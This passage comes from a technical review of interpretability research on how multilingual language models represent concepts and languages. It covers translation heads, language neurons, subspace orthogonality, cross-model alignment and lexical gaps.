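They also had to decide which token of the translation to measure. They supplied the correct translation one token at a time and chose the point where the predictions from the clean and corrupted prompts differed most. The choice had little effect on which heads ranked highest, and even the first token usually identified much the same ones. This is somewhat reassuring about the earlier experiments that measured only the first token of a word.

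The study covered eleven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It tested translation in both directions between English and ten other languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof). For each part of the task, only 5 to 10 attention heads stood out, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions.

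Most language heads were not translation heads. The top 5 per cent of each shared about 23 per cent of their members (a Jaccard index of 0.13). The two groups are therefore largely separate, but they overlap more than two random groups of this size, which would share only about 5 per cent.

#### Translating without instructions

Lasnier and colleagues then gave Gemma 3 12B a sentence with no examples or instruction. To make it translate, they averaged each selected head's output over many clean prompts and added the resulting steering vector at that head's layer. With vectors from about 1 per cent of the heads in each group, the model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction, but it translated poorly with vectors from only one group.

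An average over many sentences cannot contain the meaning of the particular sentence to be translated. The vectors from the translation heads must therefore convey something like "write a sentence with the same meaning", while the meaning itself reaches the output by another route. In this respect, the translation heads are closer to function vector heads than to concept induction heads, which pass on the meaning of a particular word. Both research groups tested Llama 2 7B, so it should be possible to compare the two sets of heads directly.

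If the translation heads convey only this general task, their vectors should work for other pairs of languages. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by combining language vectors from one translation direction with translation vectors from another. The scores hardly changed, except when low-resource languages such as Wolof were involved. The translation vectors for different pairs were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. The language vectors were similar mainly when the output language was the same, or when the two output languages were related or shared a script, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Japanese and Chinese.

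The logit lens gave similar results for a smaller Gemma model. The language vector for French mapped most strongly to tokens such as "French", "Québec" and "France", and the one for Swahili to "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation vectors mapped to an apparently random mix of tokens from many languages and scripts. They therefore do not appear to represent English, although every language pair in the study included it. Translation between two other languages, such as Chinese and Arabic, would be a stronger test of whether the model uses the same heads for all languages.

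#### Removing language heads and translation heads

The effect of ablation depended on the direction of translation. When Gemma translated out of English with 1 per cent of the language heads set to zero, it could not keep to the target language and mixed several languages in one sentence. Removing translation heads lowered quality more gradually, and the model often repeated the original sentence. When Gemma translated into English, the translation heads mattered more, and it still wrote in English without the language heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that English is the model's default and that the language heads override it.

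Other methods do not always select the same heads. An earlier study of word translation listed the most important heads for English to Chinese in Llama 2 7B. Four of its top five counted as language heads here, but its top-ranked head had almost no effect. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) removed heads one after another and reports that some matter mainly for English, some mainly for Hindi, and some for both. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes "retrieval-transition heads", which find information in one language and help the model express it in another. For most models, this paper used English text in place of the shared concept space, so a head that simply translated from English could also qualify.

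### Does translation need its own machinery?

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model translates mostly by reusing what it has learned for working in each language separately, rather than by using parts that exist only to translate, as a name like "translation heads" suggests. On this account, the model turns the original text into features shared across languages, then writes from those features as it would in any other task.

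If so, its skill in each language should predict how well it translates between them, with no adjustment for the particular pair. Brinton and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They decomposed the BLEU score for each source language $S$ and target language $T$ as

$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_S$ is an adjustment for the source language and $\beta_T$ one for the target language. This accounted for 93.2 per cent of the variation in Llama's scores and 87.9 per cent in Aya's. The target language mattered far more than the source language, perhaps because it is easier for a model to understand a language than to write it well.

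They also predicted translation scores from tests in single languages. Accuracy on a multilingual exam explained 73.9 per cent of the variation for Llama and 51.0 per cent for Aya. Adding the product of the two languages' exam scores raised these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the product adds no information about the pair beyond the two scores, so it could not reveal a special link between two languages, such as Spanish and Italian. The decomposition of the BLEU scores is better evidence, because any such link would have to lie in the 7 to 12 per cent that it leaves unexplained.

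These are correlations, and a model with a separate mechanism for each pair might produce a similar pattern if it learned each pair from the same amount of data. Brinton and colleagues therefore also looked for the heads that contributed most to correct translations in 56 directions between eight languages. They report that the most influential heads also affected the model's ability to produce grammatical text in a single language. So a head can be important for translation without being specific to it, as is true of the concept heads that supply synonyms.

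### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The experiments with heads do not show how the model combines a concept with a task and a language. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the unfinished sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* in English, French and Chinese.

The researchers first trained a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons compute, using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the neurons. Some features represent small size, for example, and others represent an opening quotation mark in French. The researchers then calculated which features influenced one another and the final answer.

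The same basic process appeared in all three languages. Features for smallness and for antonyms, most of them shared between languages, activated features for largeness. Other features detected the language from clues such as the quotation mark. Together, the largeness and language features produced "large", "grand" or "大".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the original model. They weakened one group and put in another, which they had taken from a different prompt:

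| Part of the task | Features replaced | Where | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| operation | antonym by synonym | last token, middle layers | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| operand | small size by heat | the word for "small", early layers | an antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| language | one language by another | last token, early layers | an antonym of "small" in the new language |

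The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. So the researchers could change each part without changing the other two, which is hard to explain if the model has a separate procedure for each language. However, the interventions were strong. The researchers added the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and the answer changed at about four times.

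The three procedures were similar but not identical. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The shared features for largeness often raised the probability of English words directly, while French and Chinese words relied more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output.

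"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares how often the same features responded to a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script. Larger models may therefore share more features between languages, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

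The method has important gaps. The researchers say it gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. It also takes the attention weights as given, so the diagrams cannot show a step in the French example, where the antonym features seem to affect the answer by changing where heads attend. The experiments on concept heads and features therefore cover different parts of the process, and nobody has yet traced both in the same model.

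Other attempts to change the output language through features have had mixed results. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports switching the language by changing a few frequently active language features in the final layers, but Qian and Scherrer could not switch Gemma to English with a handful of features in its middle layers. The layer, the number of features and the strength of the intervention all differed between the two studies, so the negative result doesn't show that language features are unimportant.

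### Neurons that respond to one language

Researchers looked for language in individual neurons before they turned to heads and features. In 2024, Tang and colleagues introduced language activation probability entropy, which *NeuronMoE* (2026) describes as a way to find neurons that are active mainly in one language. Researchers record how often each neuron is active in text in each language, scale these rates to add up to one, and calculate their entropy, as Wendler and colleagues did for the logit lens's predictions. The value is low if the neuron's activity is concentrated in one language.

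In a made-up example with five languages, a neuron that is active on 20 per cent of the tokens in each language has an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum. A neuron that is active on 40 per cent of French tokens and 1 per cent of tokens in each of the other languages has an entropy of about 0.62 bits, so it would count as specific to French.

When Tang and colleagues switched off a language's neurons, the model got worse at that language and at related ones. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) summarises findings that about a quarter of the neurons active in a Japanese task were also active in Chinese ones, and that disabling one language's neurons affected the other. English had fewer specific neurons than other languages, possibly because it is the default language.

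Later work has criticised selecting neurons by their activity, because a neuron can be active in French text without the model needing it for French. *CRANE* (2026) therefore ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the model's performance in a language, then masks them to check. Masking the neurons for one language harmed performance in that language much more than in others, but the same neurons also took part in processing other languages. The paper calls this specialisation "language-selective but non-exclusive".

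Tang and colleagues also lost information by counting a neuron as active only when its value was positive. A neuron with different negative values in French and German would look the same in both. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of values in each language. Removing the neurons selected this way did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the intended language, without additional harm to the others. Some of the overlap between languages in earlier studies may therefore have come from poor selection of neurons.

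Finding a language's neurons has not reliably helped researchers improve a model in that language. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Mondal and colleagues changed the values of such neurons, or retrained only them, to help skills carry over between languages, but the gains were inconsistent. This would make sense if the neurons mainly influence which language the model uses, while its skills depend on components that the languages share.

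*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* reaches a similar view by studying a common error, in which a model switches language mid-answer. It identifies small groups of neurons that help keep track of the intended language, and describes multilingual writing as an interaction between a process that maintains the language and one that represents the meaning. Gemma made the same kind of error when Lasnier and colleagues removed its language heads, so the heads and the neurons may belong to the same process.

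## How completely are meaning and language separated?

Even if different attention heads pass on a word's meaning and the language of the answer, both end up in the same residual stream. Researchers describe this arrangement as "language-agnostic", "disentangled" or "independent", but these words can stand for at least four different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The model can express the concept in any language. | One vector produces the right word in many output languages, including some that did not contribute to it. |
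| The concept can change without the language, and the language without the concept. | An intervention changes one of them, and a separate measurement shows that the other stayed the same. |
| Concept and language occupy orthogonal subspaces. | Researchers estimate both subspaces in the same layer and find no more overlap than between random subspaces of the same size. |
| Nothing of the language remains in the concept's representation. | No classifier can tell which language the representation came from. |

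Mean patching supports the first claim for common nouns in a modest number of languages. The experiments with concept induction heads and interpretable features support the second, though researchers have changed the concept more reliably than the output language. Patching doesn't test the other two claims.

The fourth claim is also ambiguous, because "the concept's representation" could mean the whole vector at a word like "Buch" or only the part that carries its meaning. Dumas and colleagues did not claim that the whole vector is free of information about German. In their example of H1, a classifier could identify the language from the vector's language part.

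A trace of the language can also be easy to detect without affecting the translation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors for BOOK and LEMON are 4 units apart, while the German and Spanish vectors for the same concept are only 0.2 apart, in a different direction. If the vectors from each language are normally distributed in that direction with a standard deviation of 0.05, a classifier with its boundary halfway between the languages identifies the language correctly about 97.7 per cent of the time. But later layers may never use this difference, which is only a twentieth of the difference between the concepts.

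### Are concepts and languages at right angles?

To test for orthogonality, researchers need a subspace for concepts and another for languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) describes a way to build both from pairs of vectors. The difference between the vectors for two translations, such as "Buch" and "libro", gives a language direction, because the meaning stays the same. The difference between the vectors for two concepts in one language, such as "Buch" and "Zitrone", gives a concept direction. Many language directions span the language subspace, and many concept directions span the concept subspace.

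Let the columns of $A$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept subspace, and let the $k$ columns of $B$ do the same for the language subspace. One common measure of overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\lVert A^\top B \rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. The value is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if the language subspace lies entirely inside the concept subspace. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a random subspace of 400 dimensions has an expected overlap of 400/4,096, or about 0.10, with any language subspace. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Angles close to 90 degrees are therefore common in such a large space, even between things that have nothing to do with each other.

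Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, measured such angles, but mainly between one language and another. They studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. For each of the 28 pairs, they collected translations that are single tokens in both languages and averaged the differences between the two tokens' output vectors. For English and French, this average is a direction that leads from English words to French ones.

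They did not measure the angles in the ordinary way. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary, their "causal inner product" of two directions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\langle a, b \rangle_{\mathrm{C}} = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b.$$

This gives less weight to directions in which all tokens vary a lot. For example, the ordinary inner product of $a = (2, 1)$ and $b = (2, -1)$ is $4 - 1 = 3$, a cosine of 0.6. If tokens vary four times as much along the first entry as along the second, so that $\Sigma$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the causal inner product is $4/4 - 1 = 0$, which makes the two directions orthogonal.

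Under this measure, most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Contrasts that share a language should overlap. If English, French and German were three equally long vectors at right angles, for example, the directions from English to French and from English to German would have a cosine of 0.5. The exceptions among contrasts with no shared language tended to involve related languages or ones the model represents poorly. German also overlapped with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. Text from French and Spanish Wikipedia separated along directions involving French or Spanish, as expected, but also to some extent along the direction from Italian to Portuguese.

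Languages of one family formed a regular shape. The four Germanic languages lay roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron, with similar languages closer together, and the tetrahedron was nearly perpendicular to a direction for the whole family. Adding language directions to the model's vectors steadily shifted the probabilities of individual tokens towards the intended language, but gave Marinov and colleagues little control over the text the model wrote.

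Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that near-orthogonality can arise by itself in a large space, and they rely more on the pattern of exceptions. That pattern is good evidence that related languages have related directions. It is much weaker evidence about whether meaning is separate from language, because 28 of their 31 contrasts were between languages. Output vectors also belong to tokens that are mostly words or pieces of words in particular languages, so the vectors for concepts in the middle layers could be arranged differently.

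The choice of inner product also limits what the result shows, because any two subspaces that share only the zero vector are orthogonal under some inner product. The causal inner product is justified independently of the result, but subspaces that are orthogonal under it may not be orthogonal in the ordinary sense, which Dumas and colleagues used in their example of H1.

### Language in every layer

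Many studies place language-specific information in the first and last layers and shared concepts in between. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn challenge this division with evidence from Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged each sentence's token vectors. For each layer and language, they then averaged these sentence vectors to get a centroid.

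In the first, eighth and last layers, 98 or 99 per cent of sentences lay closest to the centroid of their own language. Transcripts of TED talks gave similar results. A classifier trained to recognise about 200 languages had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer. Random guessing would score about 0.005.

These results rule out the fourth claim for whole sentence vectors in this model, but they don't count against a clean separation of meaning and language. Suppose each vector is exactly a concept part plus a language part, at right angles to each other. Let $\bar z$ be the average concept part. The squared distance from a sentence in language $\ell$ to the centroid of language $m$ is then

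$$\lVert (z_C + z_\ell) - (\bar z + z_m) \rVert^2 = \lVert z_C - \bar z \rVert^2 + \lVert z_\ell - z_m \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every centroid, and the second is zero only if $m$ is the sentence's own language. Every sentence would therefore lie closest to its own language's centroid in every layer. Martins and Dunn used a slightly different distance, but the reasoning is much the same. They also say that their results do not rule out language-agnostic information about concepts in the middle layers.

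Sentence averages also make the language easy to identify, because they include articles, word endings and other grammatical material. Dumas and colleagues patched only the last token of a noun, which may contain less of this material.

Another of their experiments shows that the language information does not come only from spelling. They collected 70 strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each string and averaged the vectors for only the original string's tokens. The preceding sentence changed the string's position relative to the centroids, most of all in the intermediate layers. So the model had carried information from the preceding sentence into the vectors for the same words. Some of that information may have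 been about content rather than language, since the preceding sentences did not all mean the same thing.

Martins and Dunn also conclude that the model treats the ambiguous strings as closer to Spanish, but their figures make this hard to assess. At layer 8, 77 per cent of these strings were nearest the Portuguese centroid. At layer 16, even among the strings with a Portuguese context, 97 per cent were nearest the French centroid. Centroids based on parliamentary speeches may therefore be unreliable for short strings from the news.

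### What happens when researchers remove the language directions?

A stricter test is to estimate the language subspace, delete it from the vectors, and train a classifier to identify the language from what is left. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports such a test on four open-weight models, with two ways of estimating the subspace. Linear classifiers still identified the language almost perfectly, so neither subspace contained all the information about language. The remaining information could be anywhere outside the deleted subspace, not necessarily among the concept directions.

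*Steering beyond Language* (2026) used a less sensitive measure. It describes a method for removing language directions from text embeddings, which are vectors for comparing the meanings of texts. Before the removal, automatic clusters of the vectors matched the languages with a score of 0.569, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Afterwards, the score was 0.148. The removal also increased the distances between unrelated sentences in the same language more than the distances between translations, so meaning had more influence on which texts were close together.

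Both results can be right. Clustering finds the largest differences among vectors, while a classifier trained on labelled examples can use very small ones, as in the invented case of German and Spanish above. Removing a language subspace may therefore stop the vectors from grouping mainly by language but leave enough difference for a classifier to identify the language.

*Beyond Accuracy* also bears on whether the language can change without the content. Qwen2.5-7B was given maths problems in several languages after various interventions on the language subspace. The intervention that raised accuracy most also made the model answer in the wrong language more often. Only one intervention increased the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language, and only by 1.60 percentage points. The model could evidently solve problems while its output language changed, which is consistent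 with some separation between meaning and language. But small changes to the prompt raised accuracy by similar amounts and also led to more answers in the wrong language, so the gains are weak evidence that the interventions isolated a part of the model that represents language.

### English and Mandarin in curved regions

The tests above treat concepts and languages as directions or flat subspaces. If a concept instead occupies a curved region, those tests might miss some of the sharing between languages. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked for such regions, which they call concept manifolds.

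They collected the vectors of up to 100,000 tokens from English and Mandarin text, separately for each layer. One program reduced each vector to 50 numbers using a method designed to keep neighbouring vectors together, and a second program searched for dense groups. They treated each group as a concept and gave every token a degree of membership in each. Neither program used information about which words were translations of each other.

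They then took 5,000 English sentences with their Mandarin translations. For each sentence, they added up the memberships of its tokens and scaled the totals to sum to one. If $p_c$ is the resulting share of concept $c$, the "shared mass" of a sentence and its translation is

$$\sum_c \min\big(p_c^{\text{EN}},\, p_c^{\text{ZH}}\big).$$

For instance, a sentence with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three concepts and a translation with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 have a shared mass of $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7$. Unrelated sentences also have some shared mass, because both contain things like full stops. Specht and colleagues therefore shuffled the Mandarin sentences 200 times and subtracted the average for these mismatched pairs. Averaged over all layers, the results were:

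| Model | Translations | Mismatched pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.0009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.0242 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.0487 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.0430 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.0392 |

Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing is not universal but depends on training. They present this as evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on the same representation of reality as they improve. But GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English, so it probably had few Mandarin concepts to share. The contrast between Llama and Qwen is more informative, since Qwen's developers trained it on 119 languages including Mandarin. Those two families also differ in their tokenizers and other training data, so the comparison can't show that the amount of Mandarin made the difference.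 Within the Qwen family, larger models did not share more.

The differences of a few per cent could understate how many concepts are shared. Typically, fewer than half of the tokens belonged to any group, and a constant offset between English and Mandarin could put "book" and 书 in separate groups even if their concept parts were identical. The measure could also overstate sharing, because translations tend to have similar punctuation and sentence structure. When a language model labelled the shared groups, the labels showed early peaks in shared meaning, but much of the difference came from unlabelled groups.

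The largest differences appeared early, at layer 2 in Llama and between layers 7 and 10 in the Qwen models. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that translations were most similar in the middle layers. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues compared whole sentences, while Specht and colleagues grouped individual tokens.

### Fitting a map between languages

Two languages can also have the same arrangement of concepts in different parts of the space. Mikolov and colleagues had found such a resemblance between separately trained word vectors with a simple linear map. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* describes a stricter test on ten multilingual models. Peng and Søgaard allowed the map only to rotate or reflect the vectors, so it could not change the distances between concepts. If the rows of $X$ are vectors for concepts in one language and the rows of $Y$ are those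 for the same concepts in another, the map is

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2.$$

This is a Procrustes problem, and its exact solution is the map $PQ^\top$, where $P S Q^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$.

The study took 4,397 nouns from the WordNet dictionaries of English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai. For each language other than English, it used 3,000 concepts to fit a map from that language's vectors to the English ones, then tested the map on the rest by checking whether the nearest English vector belonged to the right concept. When Llama 2 13B was prompted to summarise each concept in one word, 59.27 per cent of the French concepts matched without a map. With a map, the model matched 63.48 per cent of abstract concepts in French, 26.01 per cent in Japanese and only 2.15 per cent in Thai.

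When Peng and Søgaard also used the test concepts to fit the map, the results were similar across languages. They infer that all the languages are almost equally easy to align. That conclusion seems too strong, because vectors in Llama 2 13B have 5,120 entries, which is more than the number of concepts. A rotation in so many dimensions can match a large part of even an arbitrary list of pairs. The results for concepts not used to fit the map are safer evidence, and they show good alignment for French and little for Thai.

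### Moving a country between separate models

All of those models learned several languages at once. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues used the Goldfish family of small models for the rotations between single-language models in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. The models in the main experiments have 12 layers and 125 million parameters. The models share a design but have separate vocabularies, parameters and training texts. In a check of the training data for eight languages other than English, at most 0.1 per cent of the lines were English.

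For each pair of languages, they fitted a Procrustes map, a type of rotation, on about 4,000 sentences and their translations, then tested it on about 1,000 others. The nearest vector in the other model belonged to the right translation in 0.2 per cent of cases without the map and 88.7 per cent with it. More flexible maps brought the vectors closer together on average but found the right translation less often, in about 81 per cent of cases. The resemblance is only partial, however. In the middle layers of the pairs they examined, the mismatch left after rotation was 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target vectors. It lay mostly in directions along which the target vectors vary little.

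They then tested whether the second model could use a rotated vector. Suppose the English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads the same sentence about Italy, "Die Hauptstadt von Italien ist". The procedure was:

1. Save the English model's vector at the last token of "France" after every layer.
2. Rotate each saved vector with the map for that layer.
3. Run the German model, and replace its vectors at the last token of "Italien" with the rotated ones, from a chosen layer onward.
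4. Check whether the probability of "Paris" has risen compared with an unpatched run.

Zhou and colleagues moved vectors from the English model into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models. They used 30 countries, which give $30 \times 29 = 870$ pairs of a source country and a different target country. The probability of the source country's capital rose in 66 to 85 per cent of these pairs, depending on the language. With vectors from the target model itself, which set an approximate upper limit, it rose in 76 to 98 per cent.

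In one control, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English ones raised the probability about half the time. In the other, English vectors without the rotation raised it in fewer than half the cases, so the German model could not use them directly. The maps had been fitted on whole sentences, mostly from news and similar text, and nobody adjusted them for country names.

The figure for German was 85 per cent, but the researchers chose the first patched layer separately for each target language to get the best results. When they fixed it at layer 2 and tested other facts as well, the results for German were:

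| Fact | Cases | German vector | Rotated English vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital of a country | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| country of a city | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| continent of a country | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| city of a landmark | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |

The rotated vectors did clearly better than the random ones for all four. In the last column, random vectors raised the probability of the right continent in only 5.3 per cent of cases, so 50 per cent is not a natural chance level.

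The measure of success is lenient. A patch would count as a success if it raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, even if the model still gave "Rom" (Rome) 60 per cent. The paper's abstract describes the patch as flipping the prediction to the English model's answer, but this measure cannot show that. A patch that made every capital more likely would also score well. The random vectors do not rule this out, because they need not resemble a country. A better control would patch in France and compare "Paris" with the capital of a third country, such as Madrid.

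### Similar structure or a common concept?

A successful map shows that two sets of vectors have a similar arrangement, but not that a model uses one representation for both languages. In the earlier two-number example of H2, German and Spanish used the same two entries in opposite ways. Swapping the entries is a reflection, so a Procrustes map would align the languages perfectly even though they share no representation.

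The separate English and German models have no parameters in common, so they cannot share an internal state. The similarity between them must come from what they learned, perhaps because English and German texts describe the same world and both mention France in connection with Paris, wine and the euro. In one sense the two models have the same concept of France, much as two people can. Zhou and colleagues have this sense in mind when they argue that language-agnostic concepts can emerge from text alone.

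Dumas and colleagues asked whether one model uses a common state across languages, so it matters that their patches worked without any rotation. Unrotated vectors failed between separate models. Patching is therefore better evidence for a shared representation than similarity or linear alignment, since representations of languages learned separately can also be similar.

None of the 2026 studies contradicts the patching results, because a model can translate a patched vector even if the vector also contains plenty of information about its original language. But together they support only the limited conclusion that the vector for a common noun contains something the model can use to produce output in several languages. Researchers should not claim that the middle layers contain no information about language, or that meaning and language are known to lie at right angles.

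The outputs of the concept induction heads would be a good place to test the fourth claim, because they seem to carry a word's meaning but not the output language. Researchers could collect these outputs for the same nouns in many languages and train a classifier to identify the input language. If the classifier failed, that would be some evidence that the outputs don't encode the input language. If it succeeded, researchers could remove the directions it used and repeat the patch. A patch that still worked would suggest that the outputs contain information about the input language that translation doesn't need.

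## What happens when languages divide meanings differently?

All the experiments so far start from a list that gives each concept one or a few words in every language. This works well for LEMON, but less well where languages divide meanings differently. The words listed for one concept then differ in meaning, so it is unclear which concept a shared representation would represent.

Four situations cause trouble:

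| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| One language has narrower words | German "Kater" is a male cat. Chinese separates a father's younger brother (叔叔), a father's older brother (伯伯) and a mother's brother (舅舅), who are all "uncle" in English. |
| One word has unrelated senses | "Kater" also means a hangover. |
| One word covers two related concepts | French "femme" means both "woman" and "wife". |
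| A language has no single word | English has none for German "Waldeinsamkeit" (solitude in the woods). |

A word can belong in more than one row. For instance, English has a broad word, "uncle", that covers all three Chinese words for uncles, but it has no single word for a mother's brother.

### Narrower words

The German set for CAT contains "Katze" and "Kater", so a model that answers "Kater" gets full credit even though its answer is more specific than the question. This hardly matters for "cat", but it matters more for "uncle". Suppose a prompt asks for the Chinese for "uncle", and the model gives 叔叔 a probability of 0.70, 舅舅 0.15 and 伯伯 0.10 (invented figures). The score is 0.95 if all three words are accepted and 0.70 if only 叔叔 is. Neither score shows that "uncle" doesn't determine which Chinese word is correct, so the model had to guess.

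The same blind spot can hide a loss of meaning in a patching experiment. If the source word means a mother's brother and the patched model outputs 叔叔, the score for UNCLE stays high, even though 叔叔 means a father's younger brother.

*Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) classifies such mismatches as problems of "specificity", one of its 13 types of untranslatability. Its example is the Chinese sentence 叔叔来了, whose English translation, "My uncle is here", leaves out which kind of uncle is meant.

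### Words with more than one meaning

A model that translates "Kater" as "hangover" is correct but scores zero for CAT. Conversely, a prompt that asks for the German for "hangover" should make the token "Kat" likely, which also counts towards CAT.

The two meanings of "femme" are related, unlike those of "Kater". Colexification is the use of the same word form for two different concepts in a language, a definition that *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (2026) credits to François (2008). Strictly, this definition covers "Kater" too. To distinguish related meanings from unrelated ones, researchers use software to search word lists from many languages. A pairing found in several unrelated language families probably reflects a connection in meaning, while one found in a single language may be an accident.

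"Femme" is in the French word sets for both WOMAN and WIFE, so its probability counts in full towards each. If that probability is 0.8, both concepts score at least 0.8, whichever one the model represented. If answers are instead scored against a single reference word, a correct answer such as "woman" can count as an error, as it did for Körner and colleagues.

Dumas and colleagues' rule against shared tokens prevents this double counting, but it also leaves only the easy cases, pairs of concepts for which every language in the experiment has separate words. Success with BOOK and LEMON is little evidence that a model can separate two concepts that some of its languages express with the same word.

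Compound words shrink the pool further. In partial colexification, the word for one concept forms part of the word for another. The German word for "glove" is "Handschuh" (literally "hand shoe"), so HAND and GLOVE may share the starting token "Hand", which would exclude them from the test.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) examined concepts that languages often express with the same word. It used the encoder of NLLB-200, a Meta translation model, and 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. It compared 201 pairs of concepts that share a word in at least three language families with 3,258 pairs that share a word in none. The vectors for the first group were more similar by 1.43 standard deviations. The gap was almost the same, at 1.41, when the study excluded cases where a language uses the same or a similar word for both concepts.

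The similarity therefore doesn't come only from shared spelling. Languages that use one word for two concepts may pull them together in the model, but the similarity could equally arise because related concepts occur in similar sentences in every language. In either case, the boundary between two such concepts is less sharp than their separate sets of words suggest.

Mathewson also found that "bark", "lie" and "fly" had unusually dissimilar vectors across languages, and attributed this mainly to the ambiguity of the English words. Some of the dissimilarity may come from the word list. If one translator took "bark" to mean the bark of a tree and another took it to mean the bark of a dog, the model should represent their words differently.

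### No single word

The English word set for WALDEINSAMKEIT is empty, so its score is zero whatever the model writes. A researcher could add "solitude" to the set, but then a model would get full marks even if it left out the woods entirely. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) point out in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* that resources such as BabelNet often either leave out language-specific words or map them to loose equivalents. They call a concept a lexical gap if the other language has no single word for it, even if a phrase can express it.

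When a word has no direct equivalent, translators can usually find a phrase for it. Bremerman and colleagues give the example of the Spanish "sobremesa", the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. One of their English versions is "a long after-dinner conversation", and another keeps the Spanish word and explains it in brackets. On average, bilingual annotators who ranked translations of various untranslatable sentences preferred those with an explanation. A test that checks only the first token would count "after" or "long" as a failure.

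Lexical gaps also cause translation errors in ordinary use. Jung and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Khishigsuren and colleagues tested machine translation into five languages. Sentences containing kinship words with no direct equivalent in the target language, such as the English "brother", lost more meaning than other sentences.

### Finding gaps between Korean and English

Jung and colleagues wanted to find lexical gaps automatically. They expected a word with a good translation to have a close neighbour among the other language's vectors, and a word without a good translation to have none.

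They used adjectives from EVOKE, a hand-made collection of Korean and English emotion words that marks the gaps. It gave them 209 Korean words with one English translation each, 235 English words with one Korean translation each, and 19 Korean and 27 English gap words. They put each word into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and took its vector from models trained on Korean and English. For each word $x$, they then found the word $y$ in the other language with the highest value of

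$$\text{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r(x) - r(y),$$

where $r$ is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Subtracting these averages corrects for words that lie close to almost everything.

They repeated this in 4,000 versions of the vector space for each direction, varying the model, the layer, the number of dimensions, the words used for fitting, and whether they first rotated one language onto the other. Gap words tended to have lower values than other words in 94 per cent of the spaces for Korean words and 97 per cent for English ones. Rotation generally didn't help.

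Finally, they trained a classifier to combine the values from the unrotated spaces into a probability that a word is a gap:

| | Korean words | English words |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random gap word ranks above a random ordinary word | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gap words given a probability above 0.5 | 18 of 19 | 26 of 27 |

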